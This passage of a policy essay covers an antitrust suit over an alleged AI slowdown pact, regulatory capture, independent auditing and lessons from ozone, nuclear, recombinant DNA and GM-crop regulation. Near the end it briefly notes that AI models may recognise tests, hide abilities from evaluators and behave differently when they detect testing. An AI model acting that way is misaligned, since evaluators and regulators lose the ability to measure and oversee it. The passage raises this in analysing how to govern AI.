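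Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. This may be its weakness, because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough to sustain a complaint without facts that suggest an actual agreement. Four executives who praise the same idea on the same day have not necessarily agreed to act on it. Evidence of private commitments on training or release dates would make the case much stronger.

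Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, explains that the subscribers do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. They also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. American law makes much the same distinction. In *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court allowed railways to campaign together for laws that would hurt lorry companies, the kind of campaign Stigler's theory would predict. Antitrust law can therefore stop companies from making a private pact, but it generally lets them lobby for a law with the same effect.

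Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. Senators had already tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and antitrust exemptions together, though he called this his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration called the companies' exemption request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse". According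 to Law360, the companies want a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the waiver in Amodei's essay. The difference matters because permission to agree on release dates would be much more useful to a cartel than permission to compare dangerous test results.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, surveyed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance. For example, the Justice Department could state in a business review letter whether it would challenge a particular plan. One contributor preferred guidance because an agency can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for cooperation than the debate suggests.

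The contributor who considered guidance easier to withdraw also doubted that courts may weigh safety against competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. An engineers' professional society had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the Court rejected this defence. If the same reasoning applies to AI, a real agreement on pace would need authority from Congress. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, also wants Congress to regulate, but because she considers self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

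### How fixed and flexible rules fail

A fixed rule can protect established firms and outdated methods for as long as it lasts. *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (Ackerman and Hassler, 1981) documents an example. Under a 1979 American rule, new coal-fired power stations had to remove a set percentage of the sulphur from their emissions, however clean their coal was. They therefore needed expensive scrubbers even where low-sulphur western coal would have been cheaper. Eastern mining interests, whose coal was high in sulphur, had supported this approach alongside environmental groups. Older power stations were largely exempt, which gave their owners a reason to keep them running. It took until 1990 for Congress to create a market that let power stations choose their own methods.

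An AI law that required today's tests and exempted existing models could fail in the same way. It would protect companies with approved models from new competitors, and developers would keep paying for tests that models had learned to recognise.

Flexible rules give industry more opportunities to interfere. The American electrical code, which many states and cities adopt as law, is revised every three years. In 1980 its sponsor, a private fire-safety association, was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Because the review was open, makers of steel pipes were able to recruit 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which lost 394 to 390. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that a steel company could be liable under antitrust law for this.

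Regulators who adjust a rule to new data also depend on whoever supplies the data. International banking standards let large banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. Behn, Haselmann and Vig found in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022) that German banks systematically under-reported risk, especially the banks that stood to gain most from doing so. Large banks benefited at the expense of small ones. An AI rule that tightened when companies reported dangerous abilities would give those companies a similar incentive to under-report them.

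The FAA, Amodei's model for AI regulation, has had this problem too. It let Boeing employees carry out many safety checks on its behalf. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about flight-control software on the 737 MAX, an aircraft whose two crashes had killed 346 people.

A simple calculation shows when frequent reviews help. Suppose that at each review the industry has a chance *w* of weakening a sound rule, and the public has a chance *s* of restoring a weakened one. In the long run the rule is weak for a share of the time equal to

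*w*/(*w* + *s*).

If *w* is 20 per cent and *s* is 5 per cent, the rule is weak 80 per cent of the time in the long run. If better-funded public representatives raise *s* to 20 per cent, that share falls to 50 per cent. More frequent reviews speed up changes in both directions but don't alter the long-run share, so the balance between the two sides at each review matters more than how often they meet. A fixed rule does better than a flexible one if it was well written, and worse if the industry captured the original law.

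### Influence at the International Maritime Organization

An international regulator can be even further from public view. Since 1997, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, has had the main responsibility for limiting the industry's greenhouse gases. It did not adopt compulsory efficiency standards until 2011 or set a target for total emissions until 2018.

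InfluenceMap, a group that tracks corporate lobbying on climate policy, found in 2017 that 31 per cent of national delegations at a recent meeting of the IMO's environment committee included business representatives. Some small states hire private companies to run their shipping registers and let those companies help represent them. The Marshall Islands, a low-lying country that rising seas could make uninhabitable, has one of the world's largest registers, and a company based in Virginia runs it. In 2015 the country's foreign minister, Tony de Brum, came to the IMO in person to demand a limit on emissions. His government's interests differed greatly from those of the shipowners who used its flag.

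Part of Carpenter's standard is easy to meet here. Slow action on emissions conflicted with climate goals that governments had already accepted, and industry representatives took part in the decisions. Causation is harder to establish because several large developing countries had their own objections, mainly about who should bear the cost.

A later setback fits the theory badly. In October 2025 IMO members voted 57 to 49 to postpone for a year a decision on charging ships for emissions. The International Chamber of Shipping, the main association of shipowners, had supported the plan, although some shipping companies opposed it. The most effective opponent was the US government, which had threatened sanctions and port fees against countries that voted for the plan.

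Few small states employ people who can assess a frontier model, so their delegates to an AI agency might accept help from a developer, as some flag states do from registry companies. The United States and China regard their leading developers as national assets and might defend them without any lobbying. Requiring delegates to disclose their employers would help with developers' influence over small states, but it would not stop the two large states from defending their own companies. An international fund for independent technical advisers would give small states an alternative to the developers' experts.

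### Safeguards

The best evidence on how to pay evaluators comes from factories in Gujarat, India, which used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

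The same arrangement would answer much of Karpf's objection. Developers could pay a compulsory levy, and a public agency could choose the evaluators. Under the White House accord, companies hire their own auditors. Rechecking evaluations would be harder than in Gujarat, though. A second team can measure the same chimney again, but it may miss a model's hidden ability for the same reason the first team did.

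Independent expertise is expensive but affordable. An agency could pay 200 evaluators $400,000 each for $80 million a year, less than half of what AI companies and their allies gave to political groups before the midterms. The funding would have to come from a levy fixed in law, because an agency that had to ask for its budget each year would remain vulnerable to politicians the industry had helped elect.

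The effect of limiting moves between regulator and industry is less certain. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private firms had, on average, been tougher enforcers, perhaps because toughness demonstrated their skill. A long ban on later industry employment could also discourage experts from joining an AI regulator. A shorter ban that covers only companies an employee has personally evaluated would address the clearest conflict of interest and deter fewer experts.

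Open records make influence easier to detect and would supply the evidence that Carpenter's standard requires. The study of air-pollution rules suggests that an agency should publish records of the contacts it had with industry before proposing a rule, when much of the influence occurs. It could also publish the data behind each decision to tighten or relax a limit, except details that would help attackers or reveal trade secrets.

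Somebody outside the industry must then have the time and skill to read those records. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that public-interest groups should receive the same information as the regulator, take part in negotiations and have the same power to bring cases. Europe clearly needs such outside scrutiny, because technical committees write much of the detail behind the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported in 2025 that more than half the members of the main committee on AI standards came from companies or consultancies. Public representatives can be captured too, especially in AI safety, a small field where many specialists know each other or have worked for the same companies. Ayres and Braithwaite would therefore let rival groups compete for the role.

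Legislators could also make a rule harder to relax than to tighten, for example by requiring published evidence and a larger majority before raising a limit. This would protect the rule from companies that want to weaken it. It would also help any company that benefits from rules its rivals cannot afford to follow, because rules that restrict competition would be as hard to relax as rules that improve safety.

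## How precaution and adjustment worked for earlier technologies

Legislators who make a safety limit harder to relax than to tighten assume that permitting something dangerous is worse than restricting something harmless, or that governments make the first mistake more often. Earlier technologies provide some evidence on both points, but less than people on either side of the debate tend to claim.

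### How often precaution has been wrong

The best-known collection of cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second of two volumes. Most of the cases concern hazards that governments ignored for too long, such as lead in petrol. The first volume, from 2001, dates the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898, but Britain did not ban the material completely until 1999.

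These cases are good evidence that delay can do great harm. However, the editors chose them with the help of advisers rather than from a complete list of warnings, so the collection cannot show how often warnings are mistaken. For the first volume, they invited industry representatives to suggest precautions that had proved unnecessary, but no suitable examples emerged.

In the second volume, Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and found 88 cases that somebody had described as over-regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist.

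| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| People raised an alarm but regulators did not act | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
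| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Only two of the four false alarms involved restrictions on a product or technology. American regulators required a warning label on saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, by a mechanism that scientists now think does not operate in people. They also approved no new uses of food irradiation between the late 1960s and the 1980s. The other two involved excessive government programs. The government had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 for fear of a crop disease, and in 1976 it set out to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.

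After a new strain of swine flu infected 12 soldiers and killed one of them, a government adviser suggested making a vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Other officials thought distribution would then take too long. The government vaccinated 40 million people, and the epidemic never came. Officials suspended the programme after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. Hansen and Tickner still consider the decision to vaccinate defensible on the evidence of the time. Stockpiling the vaccine would have been the adaptive choice, but it would have worked only if officials could distribute the vaccine faster than the virus spread.

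The figure of 4 cases out of 88 is only the share of complaints that met a strict definition, so it doesn't show that precaution is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that an earlier version of the study called risks real on weak grounds, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. The unsettled cases matter even more. Of the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner classed as either real risks or false alarms, 4 were false alarms, or one in eight. If regulators had acted in all 32 unsettled cases and every one had proved harmless, the share would be 36 out of 64, or more than half.

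Some cases may stay unsettled because a ban prevents the use that would show whether a product is harmful. The definition also leaves out excessive rules against small but real risks. Because the list consists of complaints, it omits precautions that nobody complained about, whether or not they were necessary. The review gives good reason to doubt that history is full of bans on harmless products, but it does not show how likely the next precaution is to be a mistake.

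Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, chose their cases more carefully, though to answer a different question. They compiled a list of 2,878 risks, drew 100 at random, and judged whether Europe or the United States regulated each one more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant difference on average. Europe became relatively stricter on 21 of the risks and the United States on 14. They scored the two as equal throughout on 33, including 12 for which they found no information on regulation.

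This contradicts a popular view, set out in David Vogel's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), that Europe replaced the United States as the stricter regulator around 1990. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues reply in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (2013) that Vogel relied on prominent cases. Europe became stricter on genetically modified food, for example, but the United States became stricter on mad cow disease and fine-particle pollution.

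The random sample is also limited, because Hammitt and colleagues compared written rules rather than enforcement, gave trivial and grave risks equal weight, and did not ask which side was right. Their results still suggest that a government's general commitment to precaution, such as the one in the EU's treaties, is a poor guide to how it will treat a particular technology.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Governments responded in 1985 with the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty of the kind Singapore has suggested for AI. It provided for research and monitoring but set no limits on CFCs. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. Governments accepted these binding limits before the evidence was complete. Scientists had already found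 a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, but they did not establish that CFCs had caused it until March 1988.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote if they fail to reach consensus, and the decision binds even those who opposed it. These adjustments normally take effect six months after official notice. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and the decision was in force by March 1991. Controlling additional chemicals required a formal amendment, which came into force only in August 1992 and bound only the countries that ratified it. The protocol also allowed the parties to relax limits. According to the 1987 text on EUR-Lex, the final cut to 50 per cent would apply unless two-thirds of the parties decided otherwise, so anyone who wanted to stop the cut had to win that vote.

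Expert panels on the science, the environmental effects and the available technology report to the parties at least every four years, which gives the parties a regular occasion to revise the limits. The technology panel includes engineers from industries that use the chemicals.

Researchers disagree about whether the protocol led companies to invent substitutes or succeeded because they already had them. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) compared mentions of 14 candidate substitutes in American patents with mentions of similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Few patents mentioned the substitutes before 1987. Afterwards the number rose by about 400 per cent relative to the comparison group, or 135 per cent by a second statistical method. The estimates differ widely, but both indicate a substantial effect.

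The increase was also gradual, whereas companies that had been hiding finished inventions would have rushed to patent them once the protocol was signed. Chemists had known of the molecules for decades but still had to find out whether the molecules were toxic and how to use them in existing equipment. A 1978 American ban on CFCs in aerosols had prompted no comparable research, probably because manufacturers could switch to pump sprays.

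Dugoua argues that a modest but binding first step made later steps possible. Companies could make the early cuts cheaply by recycling CFCs and using them more efficiently. Meanwhile, their research lowered the expected cost of going further, so governments could agree on a complete phase-out in 1990 and on an earlier deadline for it in 1992. Restrictions on trade with countries outside the protocol helped by making it costly to stay out and reassuring companies that their competitors would face the same limits.

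A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost $235 billion worldwide by 2060. It estimated the benefits to fisheries, farming and materials at $459 billion, along with about 330,000 fewer deaths from skin cancer. Poorer countries had an extra ten years to comply and received money from a fund that richer countries paid into.

Compliance has been good but not perfect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They had detected the gas in air samples taken thousands of kilometres from the source, which inspectors had not found. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's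 recovery is disappearing.

Good monitoring also requires waiting for evidence of a long-term trend before changing the rules. According to WMO (2026), the 2025 ozone hole was one of the weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade (ABC News, 2026), but NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes its size to the weather and says the long-term recovery is on track. A trigger based on a single year's measurement would have relaxed the rules in 2025 and tightened them again in 2026, without good reason either time.

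### Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Robinson and Üzümcü's *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) cites nuclear weapons as a global danger that people have already managed to govern. Governments have controlled nuclear weapons mainly through an international treaty and nuclear power stations mainly through national licences, with very different results.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima, so nobody had to prove that nuclear weapons were dangerous. Five countries kept their weapons and promised to negotiate on disarmament. The others agreed not to acquire any, in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that these other countries are not diverting nuclear material. Each country declares the material it has, and inspectors count it, seal it and monitor it with cameras. The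 inspectors aim to detect within about a month if eight kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, has gone missing.

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked only what Iraq declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. In 1997 the IAEA approved a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each country decides whether to accept it, so the inspection rules have changed slowly. Nobody has ever amended the treaty itself, partly because all five recognised nuclear powers would have to agree.

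Better inspection was also not enough to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. By 1992 inspectors had worked out that North Korea's account of its plutonium was false, but the country went on to build a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 might have them within about a decade. Fuhrmann and Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) finds that countries that joined the treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after adjusting for the fact that countries with little interest in them were more likely to join. American security guarantees probably helped too. The inspections cost only about €150 million a year. The treaty also protects peaceful research. The failure in Iraq led the IAEA to adopt new methods, such as testing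 dust for traces of secret nuclear work.

Critics of precaution prefer the example of nuclear power stations. American regulators wrote the rules for these plants with little idea how likely a serious accident was. Hansen and Tickner cite an official 1975 study that put the chance of an accident like the later one at Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per year of reactor operation. For the roughly 70 reactors operating in the United States in 1979, that meant anything from one such accident every three and a half years to one every 350 years.

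A power company needed one licence to build a reactor and another to run it, and regulators could demand changes during construction. Regulators first offered a combined licence in 1989, long after orders for new plants had stopped.

It is hard to say how much of the nuclear industry's decline was due to regulation. Orders collapsed before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Hansen and Tickner report that by late 1975, power companies had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished plants and cancelled nine, largely because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Regulation may still have contributed, since safety and environmental requirements were already increasing, and delays cost more when interest rates are high.

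Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020) that more than half of the increase in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016), found that costs rose much less in many other countries and fell in South Korea, which built similar reactors repeatedly. Costs can therefore fall under nuclear regulation, but American regulation probably added to cost increases that also had other causes.

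American licensing also made it expensive to try new designs. NuScale, which develops small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on its application for design approval. Regulators certified the design in 2023, but the first planned project was canceled the same year because of rising costs.

Shutting down existing nuclear plants can be dangerous as well. Radiation from the Fukushima accident in 2011 killed very few people, if any. Japan closed its reactors after the accident, and electricity prices rose. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimate in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019) that by 2014 the higher prices had led to at least 1,280 extra deaths from cold in Japan's largest cities, because people used less heating.

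### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked colleagues worldwide to postpone the most worrying experiments, although there was no evidence that anyone had been harmed. Researchers appear to have complied.

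The pause lasted only about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if the safeguards matched the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments needed ordinary laboratory precautions, riskier ones needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria, and a few were to remain off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976, and researchers who broke them could lose their funding.

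The NIH could revise its recombinant DNA guidelines on a committee's advice, without a new law. Congress considered several bills that would have written similar rules into law, but passed none. Government scientists then tested the main fear by putting DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria in a maximum-security laboratory and exposing mice to the bacteria. They found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax the guidelines substantially in 1979, and within a few years most experiments needed no special approval.

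The guidelines did delay some laboratories by a year or two, which seems a small drawback. Stephen Hall's *Invisible Frontiers* (1987) describes the race to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team's experiment required the strictest containment, so the team had to run it at a British military laboratory, where it failed. Researchers in San Francisco destroyed early results because they had obtained them with material the NIH had not yet approved. Genentech avoided the strictest rules by using synthetic DNA, and American regulators approved its insulin in 1982.

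The rules also created demand for safer bacteria. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, engineered a strain that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The work took much longer than people at Asilomar had expected, and researchers found the strain awkward to use, but the strain allowed some experiments to go ahead under less strict physical containment.

Of the four technologies, recombinant DNA comes closest to what advocates of adaptive governance want. Scientists paused some experiments before there was any evidence of harm, investigated the danger, and relaxed the rules when it proved smaller than they had feared. This was easier because few laboratories were doing the work and no company yet depended on selling the results. Scientists set the agenda for the Asilomar meeting and mostly left aside biological weapons and the ethics of changing human genes, so the case offers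 less guidance on deliberate misuse or public opposition.

### Genetically modified crops

The European Community passed its first law on releasing genetically modified organisms in 1990, before its farmers had planted any modified crops commercially. The law required an assessment and approval for each organism. When American shipments of modified soya arrived in 1996, Europeans had just learned that mad cow disease could infect people, after years of official reassurance. Several governments lost confidence in the approval system, and the EU approved no new modified crops from 1998 to 2004.

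The European rules on genetically modified crops were designed to allow adjustment, since approvals expired and a country could impose a temporary ban if new evidence suggested a risk. But several countries kept such bans for years, even though the EU's food safety agency found that the evidence did not justify them. A World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals. In 2015 the EU allowed countries to forbid cultivation without citing a safety risk, and more than half of them did so for all or part of their territory. European farmers still grow only one modified crop, a type of maize, mostly in Spain, while the EU imports millions of tonnes of modified soya for animal feed.

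The scientific evidence became more reassuring during this time. Hansen and Tickner had listed genetically modified organisms among their unsettled cases. In *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no convincing evidence that the crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. But they also found that heavy reliance on certain weedkillers had produced resistant weeds, a major problem for farmers.

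Estimates of what Europe loses by restricting genetically modified crops depend on how widely farmers would otherwise plant them. *The Impact of the EU Regulatory Constraint of Transgenic Crops on Farm Income* (Park, McFarlane and colleagues, 2011) puts the loss to European farmers at between €443 million and €929 million a year. The higher figure is about a quarter of 1 per cent of the value of EU farm output. *Genetically Modified Crops Support Climate Change Mitigation* (Kovak, Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim, 2022) estimates that if European farmers planted these crops as widely as American farmers do, they would avoid greenhouse gases equal to 7.5 per cent of the EU's farm emissions, mainly because higher yields would reduce the pressure to clear land elsewhere. Neither estimate includes the value that many European consumers place on avoiding these crops.

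The damage to research may have been greater. A 2003 report by the European Commission's research centre found that applications for field trials had fallen by 76 per cent since 1998. In 2012 the German company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States. Unlike the limits on CFCs, the European rules did not direct this research towards a safer substitute.

The main warning for advocates of precaution is how long the rules have persisted. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the old law also covered crops made by newer, more precise gene editing. Negotiators from the European Parliament and the member states did not reach a provisional deal that would relax the rules for many of these crops until December 2025. The law had always allowed for revision, but politicians had little to gain from approving a product that voters distrusted and could easily do without.

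### Where the comparisons with AI break down

AI is advancing much faster than any of these technologies did while governments were regulating them. The IAEA took six years to respond to its failure in Iraq with a model for stronger inspections. The ozone panels produce a full assessment every four years, and each takes about two years from the first discussion paper to the final report, according to NOAA's timetable for the latest one. If the measured ability of AI systems doubled every six months, it would double eight times between assessments, a 256-fold increase. An AI treaty could usefully adopt the Montreal Protocol's voting rule, but it would need a much faster timetable.

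AI also has few known substitutes. In 1987 chemists could already name the most promising replacements for CFCs, but nobody can name a system that would be as useful as a frontier model without its dangerous abilities. The same general skills often make a model both useful and dangerous. Narrow systems could replace frontier models for some purposes, such as designing drugs, and a binding limit would give companies a reason to develop these narrower systems. But Dugoua's evidence comes from a case where researchers knew roughly what they were looking for, so it is weaker support for the idea that limits on AI would produce a general substitute.

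AI's military value further weakens the comparison with ozone, since a country that gave up CFCs lost no advantage in war. The Non-Proliferation Treaty covered weapons, but it let the leading powers keep theirs. A treaty to halt frontier AI would have to restrain the United States and China, which is much harder. AI chips resemble nuclear material in that few suppliers can make them and inspectors can count them. But a thief can copy a trained model without removing anything, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

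The scientists at Asilomar did not face a military or commercial race comparable to the one in AI. They could also test their main fear with an experiment in mice. AI developers can run tests too, but an AI model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Finally, a catastrophe from AI might come without a smaller warning. Ozone thinned for years before the damage could become extreme, and the accident at Three Mile Island alarmed people without causing a disaster. Years of safe experience with recombinant DNA and modified crops were good evidence that later experiments and crops would be safe, because they were broadly similar to earlier ones. A safe year with today's AI models is weaker evidence that a more capable successor will be safe. The European experience with modified crops therefore strongly supports setting review dates rather than letting a ban continue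 by default, but it is a much weaker argument for waiting until AI has done serious harm. The AI incidents of 2026 suggest that there will be some warnings, but not that those warnings will cover the worst failures.
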